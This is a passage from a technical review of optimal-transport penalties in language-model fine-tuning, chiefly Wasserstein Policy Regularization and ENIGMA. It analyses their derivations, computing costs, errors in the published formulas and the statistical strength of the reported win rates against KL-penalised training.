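E[ r(x, y) − β · Σ_n W(π(·|x, y_<n), π_ref(·|x, y_<n)) ],

where W is the entropic transport cost and the average runs over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. Both distributions follow the same preceding text. An unusual word therefore adds to the distance at the position where the policy prefers it, and later positions start from a text that already contains it.

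To obtain a charge for each token, Na and colleagues attach a multiplier φ(i) to the requirement that row i of the coupling sums to π(i), and a multiplier ψ(j) to the requirement that column j sums to π_ref(j). Setting the derivative with respect to P(i, j) to zero gives

P(i, j) = exp(λ · (φ(i) + ψ(j) − C(i, j))).

Substituting this back leaves the dual problem, which is to maximise

Σ φ(i) · π(i) + Σ ψ(j) · π_ref(j) − (1/λ) · Σ exp(λ · (φ(i) + ψ(j) − C(i, j))).

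Exact transport requires φ(i) + ψ(j) ≤ C(i, j). Here the sum can exceed C(i, j), but the exponential term heavily penalizes a large excess. Substituting u = exp(λφ) and v = exp(λψ) turns the formula for P into the product that the Sinkhorn iterations solve for, so the iterations give φ and ψ directly.

The first sum in the dual is the average of φ over tokens drawn from the policy. Na and colleagues treat the rest of the dual as a constant and subtract β · φ(y_n) from the reward at position n, where a KL penalty would subtract β times the log-ratio. They also tried training a second network, the critic, to learn the dual potentials of the exact Wasserstein distance, as is common in image generation, but this restrained the policy too weakly in preliminary experiments.

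### One training step

WPR changes only one part of a standard PPO step. With the settings that Na and colleagues list, a step runs as follows.

1. The policy generates a response of up to 256 tokens to each prompt in the batch. Sampling uses a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, and considers only the 50 most probable tokens at each position.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the score counts at the last token.
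3. The policy and the reference model each supply a next-token distribution at every position.
4. The Sinkhorn iterations find the prices at each position, and the algorithm reads off φ for the sampled token.
5. The algorithm subtracts β · φ(y_n) from the reward at position n, which gives a penalised reward R′(n).
6. With V as the value function's prediction, the surprise at position n is δ(n) = R′(n) + V(after token n) − V(before token n), and the token's advantage is δ(n) + 0.95 · δ(n+1) + 0.95² · δ(n+2) and so on.
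7. PPO makes its clipped update to the policy and trains the value function on the observed returns. The updated policy then samples the next batch.

Each token's transport penalty is treated as a constant, so no gradient passes through the Sinkhorn iterations. In the running example, where training has moved 0.3 of probability from cat to kitten, the penalty for kitten is 0.2 higher than for cat before scaling by β. With β = 0.05, the value used for summarisation, sampling kitten lowers the reward by 0.010 more than sampling cat. The KL penalty on the same task used β = 0.005. With log-ratios of log 4 for kitten and log 0.5 for cat, the difference under KL is also 0.010. This close match depends on invented ground costs, but the next calculations suggest that it isn't entirely a coincidence.

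### Two truncations and the computing cost

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a full cost table would have about 65 billion entries. Na and colleagues shrink the problem in two places. Before training, they compute each token's distances to only its 512 nearest neighbours and set all other entries of K to zero, which is equivalent to an infinite ground cost. They mirror the remaining entries to keep K symmetric.

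During training, Na and colleagues keep the policy's 128 most probable tokens, the reference model's 128 most probable tokens and the sampled token, and combine all remaining probability into one dummy entry. Each transport problem then has at most 258 entries and about 67,000 pairs, roughly a million times fewer pairs than with the full vocabulary. Including the sampled token guarantees that it has a price, although sampling from the top 50 already places it among the policy's 128. Na and colleagues do not state the ground cost between the dummy entry and ordinary tokens, which also affects the prices.

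| | KL penalty | WPR |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty computation, hours per 1,000 steps | 0.005 | 0.117 |
| Whole training step, hours per 1,000 steps | 4.481 | 4.593 |
| Peak GPU memory, GB | 64.05 | 78.98 |

With Gemma-2B on four A100 GPUs, computing the penalty takes over 20 times as long as under KL, but the whole run takes only 2.5% longer because generating text and updating the networks take far more time. On a single A100, memory use rises by 23%, nearly filling the GPU's 80 GB. The stored cost table accounts for 12.8 GB of the increase. Its size depends on the vocabulary, not the model, so it would take up a smaller share of memory for a larger model with the same tokenizer. Keeping 256 tokens from each model instead of 128 raised the time spent computing the penalty from 0.12 to 0.19 hours and did not improve results.

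### How far ten iterations get

The summarisation runs use λ = 100 and at most 10 Sinkhorn passes, and the assistant runs use at most 50. The passes stop earlier if φ changes by less than 0.0001. Whether 10 passes are enough depends on how large the ground costs are compared with 1/λ.

Take a token with no close neighbour among the candidates at its position. All its entries in K are then negligible except the one linking it to itself, and the updates reduce to u = π / v and v = π_ref / u. Starting from v = 1, after n passes the price is

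φ = (1/λ) · [log π + (n − 1) · log(π / π_ref)].

With λ = 100 and n = 10, this is 0.09 times the KL log-ratio plus 0.01 times log π. Multiplying by β = 0.05 gives the log-ratio a coefficient of 0.0045, close to the 0.005 that Na and colleagues chose for the KL penalty on the same task. For an isolated token, WPR therefore amounts to a KL penalty with a small entropy bonus. The penalty also keeps growing with every pass, because the truncated table allows no transport plan that would move the extra probability to that token.

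A close neighbour limits this growth, because the gap between two tokens' dual potentials cannot settle above the ground cost between them. In the cat-to-kitten example, the two log-ratios differ by 2.08, so at λ = 100 each pass after the first widens the gap by about 0.02. After 10 passes the gap is 0.19, just under the ground cost of 0.2. If the ground cost were 3.7, the gap would still be 0.19 after 10 passes and would need about 180 passes to converge. After n passes, the gap is roughly the smaller of the ground cost and n/λ times the difference in log-ratio.

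Embedding distances look large on this scale. For the ten most probable tokens at each position in the summarisation task, Na and colleagues measured an average distance of 3.78 after KL training and 3.59 after WPR training. If the cost table uses the same units, two typical candidate tokens don't affect each other's dual variables within 10 passes, and the ground cost matters only for unusually close pairs, such as two spellings of a word.

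Some of the paper's evidence suggests that WPR didn't always behave like KL. In its worked example, WPR gives only a small penalty to a swap between related tokens that KL penalises heavily, and Na and colleagues call the truncated iterations stable based on a convergence plot for the assistant task. The small constants that they add to denominators and logarithms also alter the simple formula above. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that WPR behaved like KL throughout, but it does mean that changing the number of passes can act like changing β, and that the summarisation runs alone aren't enough to establish how much of the penalty came from the tokens' meanings.

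### The reference-side prices are not constant

The proof that turns the transport cost into a per-token penalty contains a slip. Na and colleagues write the cost as Σ φ(i) · π(i) plus a constant that does not depend on the policy, but one of the two terms they include in that constant does depend on it. That term, Σ ψ(j) · π_ref(j), changes during training because ψ solves a problem that depends on the policy. The other term equals 1/λ, because its sum of exponentials is the total of the coupling, which is always 1.

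The exact dual potentials in the four-word example show this. With ψ = −φ as before, the reference-side sum is −0.2 × 0.10 = −0.02 after the move from cat to kitten. If training instead moves all of kitten's 0.10 probability to cat, φ for kitten becomes −0.2 and the sum becomes +0.02.

Even so, the gradient at a single position is correct, by the envelope theorem. The transport cost is the maximum of the dual problem over all choices of prices, and at a maximum, a tiny change in the prices has no first-order effect on the value. A tiny change in the policy therefore alters the cost only through the terms where π(i) appears explicitly, and there it is multiplied by φ(i). In *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters*, Cuturi and Doucet (2013) prove the matching result for exact transport, in which the prices give a valid slope even where the cost has a kink. PPO holds φ fixed while it updates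 the policy, so it uses the right gradient at that position. Differentiating through φ as well, while still leaving out the reference-side sum, would give the wrong gradient.

Na, Shin and colleagues (2026) present the argument correctly in *WASD*. They train a small language model to match the next-token distributions of a larger one, with a transport distance as the loss. They keep both sums in the dual objective, note that the dual potentials depend on the parameters of the model being trained, and use the envelope theorem to justify leaving that dependence out of the gradient.

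### The free constant at each position

The transport problem determines the token penalties at each position only up to an additive constant, which does not affect the choice among tokens at that position. Na and colleagues conclude that the constant can be ignored in training. But PPO also counts the penalties at later positions against the tokens that led there, so the constants at those positions can affect earlier choices.

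Suppose a response can begin with "The" or "A", and that the policy drifts equally far from the reference after either one. If the solver's arbitrary constant makes the later penalties add up to 0.1 more after "The", before scaling by β, training will treat "The" as worse by 0.1 · β. The value function does not remove this error, because it learns to predict the higher penalties after "The". Even a constant that was the same at every position would matter when responses differ in length, because it would be added more times in a longer response.

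For the gradient of the whole objective, each token's penalty should be its own φ plus the actual transport cost at every later position. The average of φ over the policy's tokens at a position is less than the transport cost there by the reference-side sum, apart from the fixed 1/λ. KL has no such gap, because the average log-ratio at a position equals the KL divergence there.

The size of the gap follows from starting the iterations at v = 1. Each pass multiplies v(j) by π_ref(j) divided by the current sum of column j. The reference-side sum therefore equals 1/λ times a total of KL divergences, one per pass, from the reference distribution to the column sums before that pass corrects them. It can't be negative, and it is generally larger when the policy is further from the reference. In the four-word example with λ = 10, it is 0.002 when the two distributions are equal and 0.030 after the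 move from cat to kitten, whose exact transport cost is 0.06. As a result, later drift counts too little against the tokens that lead to it. Nobody has compared runs with different constants, so how much this changes a trained policy is unknown.

Adding Σ ψ(j) · π_ref(j) to every φ in WPR would close the gap. The average charge at each position would then equal the entropic transport cost plus 1/λ, and the adjustment takes almost no computation because the iterations already produce ψ. It follows *On the sample complexity of entropic optimal transport* (2022), which, for its proofs, fixes the constant by requiring the prices on one side to average to zero under their own distribution. Cuturi and Doucet instead require the φ values to sum to zero over all outcomes, which makes the prices unique but does not in general give later positions the right average charge.

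The problem does not arise in *WASD*. Its loss has a separate gradient at each position of a given text, and no penalties from later positions are passed back to earlier ones, so the constant has no effect.

### The sign of the price

Na and colleagues define u = exp(λφ), which implies φ = (1/λ) · log u, but they print φ = −(1/λ) · log u. If the training code used that minus sign, training would reward the policy for raising a token's probability above its reference value, and drift would reinforce itself.

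The minus sign comes from the result that Na and colleagues cite. Cuturi and Doucet also print a minus sign, although their dual problem also implies a plus. They write the Sinkhorn update using the reciprocals of u and v. A minus sign would be correct if u were the reciprocal of the scaling factor, so the error may come from mixing two conventions. *WASD*, which shares its first author with the WPR paper, has a plus sign in both its formula and its algorithm.

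The experiments depend on the sign used in the training code. The instructions that Na and colleagues released with the code include the full training command, with 10 iterations, 512 neighbours, 128 tokens and β = 0.05, but omit the formula for φ. The paper's measurements suggest that the code uses a plus sign, because the Wasserstein penalties rose and fell closely with the KL penalties during training on summarisation. A reversed sign should have produced the opposite relationship.

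### What distances between token embeddings capture

Each token has the same embedding in every context, so the distance between "bank" and "shore" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The digits 7 and 8 appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings may well be close together, but swapping them in a sum makes the answer wrong. Many tokens are fragments of words, and their meaning depends on the fragments around them. The cost table also has no entries for phrases. If the policy shifts from the reference's "to sum up" to "in short", the penalty is based on the distance between "to" and "in", even though the two phrases mean the same thing.

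Because the table is fixed, it also doesn't reflect changes in how the policy represents words. One advantage is that the policy can't lower its penalty by moving the embeddings of two tokens closer together.

Each row and column of the table belongs to one token of the policy's vocabulary, so the embeddings must come from a model with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B share a tokenizer, so Na and colleagues could exchange embeddings between them. A specialised embedding model with its own vocabulary would first need a mapping between the two sets of tokens. Embeddings from the larger model did not improve the smaller policy, and they conjecture that a policy works best with distances from its own embedding space. The summaries improved slightly when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two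 embeddings and ignores their lengths.

Unlike these variants, *WASD* tests whether the penalty needs meaningful distances, though for imitation of a larger model rather than for reinforcement learning. It trained a 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 to match a 1.5-billion-parameter version, using three cost tables, and measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the smaller model's answers and reference answers. The table below gives averages over five sets of instructions and three training runs.

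| Cost table | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Distances between token embeddings | 23.94 ± 0.15 |
| The same distances, assigned to random pairs of tokens | 23.47 ± 0.26 |
| One distance for all pairs | 22.08 ± 0.07 |
| No transport (strongest earlier method) | 23.36 ± 0.07 |

Correct distances beat shuffled ones by 0.47 points, which suggests that meaning contributes something, although three runs per condition leave the size of the effect uncertain. Shuffled distances beat a single uniform distance by 1.39 points, so most of the improvement over a uniform distance came from having unequal distances, even when they were assigned to the wrong tokens. Na and colleagues did not test WPR with shuffled distances, which would have separated the effect of meaning from the effects of the entropy term, the truncation and the limited number of iterations.

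## Results of the token-level penalty

In the main experiments by Na and colleagues, a GPT-4o judge preferred the WPR-trained model to the KL-trained model in about 61% of comparisons, for both summaries and assistant replies. The choice of prompts alone can't explain a lead that large. It is harder to tell whether the lead comes from WPR's use of token meanings, because some of the evidence would look similar if WPR acted as a KL penalty of a different strength.

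### How the comparisons worked

The summarisation task used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts for which people chose the better of two summaries. The assistant task used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations for which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Na and colleagues used 20% of each dataset for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for PPO. Every method started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same reward model and made one pass over the PPO data, so the runs differed only in the penalty.

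The researchers tried eight coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.5 for each penalty, looked for values at which training stayed stable, and reported the best-performing model. Tuning the penalties separately doesn't guarantee that the resulting policies drifted equally far from the reference model, and the paper doesn't give their final distances.

Each comparison between two models used 50 validation prompts drawn at random. Both models responded to each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, and GPT-4o judged which response was better, seeing the two in random order and with the option of declaring a tie. This was repeated five times, for 250 judgments per comparison. GPT-4o judged summaries on relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, but judged assistant replies only on helpfulness, so the comparisons would not have counted a loss of harmlessness against a policy.

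### Win rates

The table gives each method's win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model (SFT) and against the KL-trained model, all with Gemma-2B. It includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint, and the α-divergence with α = 0.5, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

| Penalty | TL;DR, against SFT | TL;DR, against KL | HH-RLHF, against SFT | HH-RLHF, against KL |
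|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| WPR | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

With 250 independent judgments, a win rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.031. This gives 95% intervals of 0.55 to 0.67 on TL;DR and 0.56 to 0.68 on HH-RLHF, so both win rates are clearly above one half. Na and colleagues report similar errors, 0.029 and 0.039, which reflect variation in the prompts, the sampled responses and the judge's choices.

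They do not cover variation between training runs. The paper reports no repeated runs, and the example command released with Na and colleagues' code fixes a single random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds could end at quite different KL values, so training a second pair of models might give a noticeably different win rate.

Choosing the best of eight coefficients also adds some uncertainty. If the choice relied on the same kind of judgment, and all eight coefficients were equally good, the best one would score about 0.045 above its true win rate by luck. The KL model went through the same selection, which offsets part of this inflation.

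Measured against the starting model, WPR leads KL by 0.076 on TL;DR, or 2.7 standard errors, and by only 0.024 on HH-RLHF, which is less than one standard error. The head-to-head comparison is more sensitive, but it depends entirely on one KL-trained model.

The paper prints one example from each task. In the first, a Reddit user traps a tailgating driver outside an apartment gate. The KL model's summary includes an age for the driver and a "minor fender bender", neither of which is in the post. The WPR model's summary avoids both errors, largely by reusing phrases from the post, but it wrongly describes the gate as rising, rather than coming down, when it blocked the driver. In the second, a user asks for a letter to a birth parent. The KL model gives advice about writing one, while the WPR model writes the letter. GPT-4o preferred the WPR model's response both times.

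### A problem with the f-divergence baselines

WPR beats all six f-divergences, but five of them probably did not get a fair test. On TL;DR, forward KL and total variation made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. Na and colleagues attribute such failures to exploding probability ratios, but a more basic explanation follows from the penalty formula.

Each baseline penalizes the sampled token by f(t)/t, where t is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The average of this penalty over the policy's own tokens is the correct divergence. But PPO treats the penalty as a fixed reward, so its updates follow the divergence's gradient only if the penalty also equals f′(t), the slope of the divergence with respect to the token's probability, up to an additive constant. Only reverse KL meets this condition, because its f(t)/t is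 log t and its f′(t) is log t + 1.

The next table shows the penalty for a token whose probability has doubled relative to the reference, and for one whose probability has halved. A penalty that limits the policy's drift should be larger for the doubled token.

| Penalty | Charge if doubled | Charge if halved | Win rate against KL on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | −0.69 | – |
| Chi-squared | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.540 |
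| Jensen–Shannon | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.204 |
| α-divergence | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.304 |
| Total variation | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.052 |
| Forward KL | −0.35 | 1.39 | 0.040 |

The chi-squared penalty is equal for the two tokens, and the four penalties below it are larger for the halved token. Training with one of those four further lowers the probability of a token that has already become less likely, which increases drift. Forward KL even rewards the policy for raising a token's probability above its reference value. Ranking the baselines by their results on TL;DR gives almost the same order as ranking them by the size of the error.

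The results on HH-RLHF don't follow this order. Forward KL came second to WPR, but its selected coefficient was 0.0001, the smallest value on the grid, at which a faulty penalty can do little harm. The explanation assumes that the code handles all the penalties as it handles KL, as the paper's description implies. If it does, the table of win rates is little evidence of how well f-divergences work when the gradient is correct. This doesn't affect the comparison between WPR and reverse KL, because both give PPO the correct slope at each position.

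On HH-RLHF, Na and colleagues found that WPR stayed above the starting model over a wide range of coefficients, while f-divergence training was stable only in narrow ranges. The same fault may explain this result, since a penalty that increases drift should become unstable as its coefficient rises.

### Other models and tasks

WPR also beat KL in every other test, but these results are weaker evidence of an advantage. With Gemma-7B on TL;DR, its win rate against KL was 0.532. Na and colleagues report no error for this figure, but if it also rests on 250 judgments, the 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.59. With Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on HH-RLHF, the win rate was 0.560, and the interval just includes 0.5. WPR's win rate on TL;DR fell from 0.608 with the two-billion-parameter model to 0.532 with the seven-billion-parameter one. That drop is 1.7 standard errors, too little to establish that larger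 models benefit less.

The Gemma-2B models trained on HH-RLHF were also tested on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Penalty | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 4.000 |
| Total variation | 4.072 |
| Chi-squared | 4.144 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 4.197 |
| Forward KL | 4.247 |
| α-divergence | 4.256 |
| WPR | 4.272 |

KL comes last here, although it beat three of the same models head to head. WPR scores 0.272 points higher than KL, but the α-divergence, which has no ground cost, scores 0.256 higher, and forward KL, with almost no penalty, scores 0.247 higher. If grades vary by about 2.5 points from one answer to the next, each model's average has a standard error of 0.2, so the whole ranking could be noise. Even if WPR's gain over KL is real, these scores are not evidence that it comes from using token meanings.

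For code generation, Na and colleagues trained CodeGemma-7B on APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests, so this evaluation doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. The reward was −1 for a program that failed to compile and −0.6 for one that crashed. Otherwise it ranged from −0.3 to 1 with the share of tests passed. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems solved at the first attempt, on 5,000 test problems.

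| Difficulty | SFT | KL | WPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 23.12 | 24.00 | 24.78 |
| Interview | 4.86 | 5.28 | 5.75 |
| Competition | 1.48 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| All | 7.84 | 8.32 | 8.79 |

WPR improves on the starting model by roughly twice as much as KL and leads at all three levels. The overall difference of 0.47 points is about 24 problems. Because both models attempted the same problems, the reliability of this difference depends on how many problems only one of them solved. Counting each problem once, the difference would reach two standard errors only if there were fewer than about 140 such problems. The average reward on the test set was also higher under WPR (−0.084) than under KL (−0.109). The paper does not list the coefficients for this task, so a weaker effective penalty under WPR could explain both gains.

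### Sensitivity to the settings

Na and colleagues varied the parts of WPR one at a time on TL;DR and measured the win rate against KL, which was 0.608 with the default settings. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance raised it to 0.644, while keeping 256 neighbours per token instead of 512 lowered it to 0.572. Keeping 64 candidate tokens from each model instead of the usual 128 gave 0.528, and keeping 256 gave 0.584. Using Gemma-7B's embeddings for the two-billion-parameter policy gave 0.556. They also varied λ and the number of Sinkhorn passes, and cutting the passes from 10 to 5 reduced the win rate to 0.328.

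Without that run, the ten versions of WPR on this task have an average win rate of 0.576, with a standard deviation of 0.037, only slightly more than the 0.031 expected from judging noise. So most of these settings made no detectable difference, and the 0.608 may be slightly high by chance. All ten versions beat KL, so the headline result probably doesn't depend on one lucky WPR run. But all ten appear to have been compared with the same KL-trained model, and if that model came from an unlucky run, all ten win rates would be too high.

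### What the two penalties measured during training

The most direct evidence on drift compares the penalties themselves. Na and colleagues recorded the Wasserstein and KL penalties during TL;DR training, multiplied each by its tuned coefficient and rescaled the two together to run from 0 to 1. The correlation was 0.917, and the line fitted to the points had a slope of 0.579, with many points below it. The Wasserstein penalty therefore tended to rise with the KL penalty, but by less. If the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, the standard deviation of the Wasserstein penalty was about 0.63 times that of the KL penalty. This comparison doesn't show how far the two final policies had drifted.

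In a second test, Na and colleagues checked whether the penalties track changes in meaning. They compared responses from the reference model and the trained policy using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts by matching their words through a language model's context-dependent embeddings. They then correlated the scores with the negative of each average penalty, so a higher correlation means that the penalty is more consistently smaller when the responses are more alike.

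| Penalty | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| Wasserstein | 0.216 | 0.175 |

All four correlations are weak. The Wasserstein penalty accounts for about 5% of the variation in BERTScore on TL;DR and 3% on HH-RLHF. Some weakness is unavoidable, because two randomly sampled responses to the same prompt can differ even when the models are identical. The Wasserstein penalty correlates with BERTScore slightly more strongly than KL does on TL;DR, and clearly more strongly on HH-RLHF, where KL's correlation is almost zero.

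One explanation for this pattern is semantic. HH-RLHF training used up to 50 Sinkhorn passes, five times as many as TL;DR, and with more passes the ground cost can limit the penalty more. A simpler explanation is that a few tokens with extreme log-ratios can dominate an average KL penalty, so any penalty that limits those extremes might correlate better with BERTScore, whether or not its limits depend on meaning.

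The paper also examines one response token by token. When asked about the largest fair in Massachusetts, the trained model began a list with "Boston Fair". At the word "fairs", the policy had moved probability between related tokens, and the KL penalty was large while the Wasserstein penalty was small. Later, at "Fair", the policy had moved probability towards unrelated tokens, and the Wasserstein penalty was large. A semantic penalty should behave this way, but this is a single response chosen as an illustration, and a count of how often the two penalties disagree like this would be stronger evidence. Na and colleagues also found that the most likely next tokens were closer together in embedding space after WPR training, which is more relevant to diversity than to drift.

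### How much of the effect is semantic

For a token with no close neighbour among the candidates, WPR amounts to a KL penalty with coefficient β · (n − 1) / λ after n passes, plus an entropy bonus with coefficient β / λ. Na and colleagues do not report this calculation, which assumes that their code does not rescale embedding distances.

Many tokens were probably isolated in this way. When λ = 100, an entry of K, exp(−λ · C), becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic once two tokens are more than about 1 apart. Likely candidates are about 3.7 apart on average, which gives an entry of exp(−370). Na and colleagues warn that K collapses towards zero when λ is too large. Zhu and colleagues say that poorly scaled entropic regularisation can make a transport method fail, and their rule of thumb would give a λ of about 0.3 here.

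If WPR acted mainly as a KL penalty, its performance should depend on this coefficient. The runs that varied λ and the number of passes provide a test of this. The table assumes that β stayed at 0.05 throughout. The separately tuned KL penalty used a coefficient of 0.005.

| λ | Passes | Implied KL coefficient | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.0020 | 0.328 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00225 | 0.612 |
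| 100 | 10 | 0.0045 | 0.608 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.0090 | 0.564 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.0145 | 0.536 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0450 | 0.552 |

Below the first row, the win rate falls gradually as the implied coefficient grows, as it would if the penalty were becoming too strong, but the differences are within judging noise. The first two rows are much harder to explain if the penalty is effectively a KL penalty. Their implied coefficients are nearly equal, yet one model lost to KL about two times in three and the other won 61% of the time. The entropy bonus was twice as large in the losing run, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because the run with 10 passes at λ = 100 had the same bonus as the losing run and also won 61% of the time.

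Na and colleagues attribute the failure with 5 passes at λ = 100 to insufficient convergence. However, when convergence is slow, doubling λ roughly doubles the number of passes needed, so the run with 10 passes at λ = 200 should have been about as far from convergence, yet it did not fail. Both runs may have been close to the point where training becomes unstable. Repeating each run with several seeds would test this.

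Other results are also evidence that WPR is not just a KL penalty with a different coefficient. At λ = 10, the implied KL coefficient is nine times the tuned value. WPR still beat KL at this setting, even though the grid search had rejected a KL coefficient of 0.05. On HH-RLHF, with 50 passes and β = 0.0005, the implied coefficient is 0.000245, about a quarter of the tuned KL value of 0.001. The KL grid included values on either side of 0.000245, namely 0.0001 and 0.0005, and neither was the best choice. If WPR were simply a weaker KL penalty, one of those settings should have done about as well as WPR.

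The measured penalties support the same conclusion. With coefficients of 0.0045 and 0.005, the slope between the two penalties on TL;DR should have been about 0.9, well above the observed 0.579. An isolated token's penalty also keeps changing by a hundredth of its log-ratio at every iteration, yet Na and colleagues report that the iterations converged for HH-RLHF. They could converge without any semantic effect if the two models gave most tokens nearly the same probability. A ground cost that limits the penalty between close neighbours would explain both the convergence and the lower slope.

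These results make it unlikely that the penalty is simply equivalent to KL, but they don't show how much of the win rate depends on meaning. Changing a penalty's form or strength can improve results without any semantic information. In *Beyond KL Divergence*, Yuan, Khandoga and Sankarapu (2026) replaced KL with half the sum of squared differences between the two models' token probabilities, a measure with no ground cost. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a variant of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Over three seeds, accuracy averaged 86.7% with the squared difference and 81.2% with KL.

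Even that gain may have little to do with the choice of divergence. Yuan and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.0001 for the new penalty and 0.01 for KL. Half the sum of squared differences cannot exceed 1, so the penalty at any position was at most 0.0001. The model may have improved mainly because the penalty barely restrained it. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the same change raised accuracy only from 59.8% to 60.2%.

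Shuffling the cost table would separate the effect of meaning from these other effects. The experimenter would apply one random reordering of the vocabulary to both the rows and the columns of the table before training, so the table would contain the same distances but between the wrong pairs of tokens. λ, the truncations and the number of passes would stay the same. β would need retuning, because likely candidates at a position tend to be related, and shuffling would usually move them further apart and strengthen the penalty. If the shuffled model still beat KL about 61% of the time, the lead would not come from the ground cost's meaning. *WASD* made this comparison for imitation of a larger model and found that correct distances had only a small advantage over shuffled ones.

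A second control would drop the Sinkhorn iterations and penalize each token directly with the isolated-token formula. On TL;DR, that penalty is 0.0045 times the log-ratio plus 0.0005 times log π. This control would take no more compute than ordinary KL training and would show how much of the gain depends on transport. For either control, about 800 judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 0.55 between two given models, and several training seeds per condition would show whether the difference holds across runs.

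## Transport penalties on hidden states

A penalty on hidden states avoids one limit of Wasserstein Policy Regularization, whose token embeddings ignore context. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each position in a text. They depend on the preceding text, and the model derives its next-token probabilities from the last layer's state. The main example is ENIGMA, a training method from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC). In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter Google model, with a transport penalty on hidden states in place of the KL penalty.

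### A forerunner from 2020

In *Sequence Generation with Optimal-Transport-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained small recurrent networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning. Their loss combined the usual likelihood loss, a reinforcement-learning loss, and the transport cost between the words of the model's output and the words of a human-written answer. The ground cost was one minus the cosine similarity of two word embeddings. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as a regulariser between "generated and reference" sequences. The reference is the human-written answer, so the transport term pulled the network towards correct outputs, not towards a starting model.

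Picking a word is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so Chen and colleagues replaced each picked word with a weighted mixture of word embeddings. This let them train the network on the transport loss. The matching ignores word order, so the loss between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is zero, and they relied on the reward for learning longer phrases. They also trained the embeddings along with the network, so training could lower the loss by moving embeddings closer together.

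On English–German translation, the BLEU score (overlap with human translations) was 26.44 with likelihood alone, 27.79 with transport added, and 28.13 with transport and reinforcement learning. On captioning, reinforcement learning scored 110.4 on CIDEr, another overlap measure, and 111.8 with transport. Without the transport term, the validation score dropped sharply when training switched from likelihood to reinforcement learning, but there was no such drop with it. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that transport had limited the network's exploration.

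### How ENIGMA computes its penalty

ENIGMA trains a model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from a collection of worked answers. The basic reward is 1 if a completion puts its reasoning and answer in the required tags, and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer is right. Each prompt also contains one of nine ABC editorial principles, such as a duty not to misrepresent any perspective. A mutual-information term trains the model to write completions that are more probable under their own prompt and principle than under the others in the batch. A small extra reward, based on the same idea, separates completions that have the same format reward.

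Training changes only the adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen original weights. Switching the adapters off recovers the reference model, so there is no need to store a second copy. Computing the transport penalty takes five steps.

1. The policy writes four completions, of up to 256 tokens each, for every prompt.
2. The model processes the completions with the adapters on and again with them off. The trainer keeps the last-layer hidden states at the completion tokens.
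3. The trainer averages the states over each completion and scales the average to length 1. Each completion now has one policy vector and one reference vector.
4. The trainer computes the Sinkhorn divergence, the entropic transport cost corrected for each set's cost to itself, between the policy vectors and the reference vectors. It uses at most 512 completions.
5. After a 200-step warm-up, the trainer multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and adds it to the loss.

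This takes much less compute than solving a transport problem at every token. A full batch of 512 vectors gives about 262,000 pairs, and the trainer solves three transport problems of this size per batch, one between the two sets and one between each set and itself.

The software library, GeomLoss, uses half the squared distance as its ground cost, as a comment in PythonOT's *Source code for ot.bregman._geomloss* confirms. For vectors of length 1, this cost equals one minus their cosine similarity and ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. ENIGMA's blur setting of 0.12 corresponds to an entropic strength 1/λ of 0.12², or 0.0144. Two vectors about 10 degrees apart have a ground cost of that size, so the transport plan mixes vectors closer than this almost regardless of the distance between them.

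Seneque and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero. They combined KL and transport penalties in many runs, some with a controller that adjusted the KL coefficient, and report that the combination hurt stability. They give no figures, and they suggest in their appendix that a small KL penalty might steady larger runs, so the finding may be specific to their set-up. Without KL, no term in the loss directly limits how far token probabilities move from the reference over the whole of training.

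### What the gradient changes

In Wasserstein Policy Regularization, the penalty affects the policy only through the reward. ENIGMA instead differentiates the penalty through the hidden states. For completion i in a batch of B, the gradient with respect to its vector is

(1/B) · (m_self(i) − m_ref(i)).

Here m_ref(i) is the average of the reference vectors that the transport plan matches with vector i, and m_self(i) is the same average under the plan that transports the policy's set of vectors to itself. When the blur is small compared with the gaps between vectors, m_self(i) is vector i, and training pulls that vector directly towards its match. The gradient passes back through the averaging to every token's state and on to the adapters.

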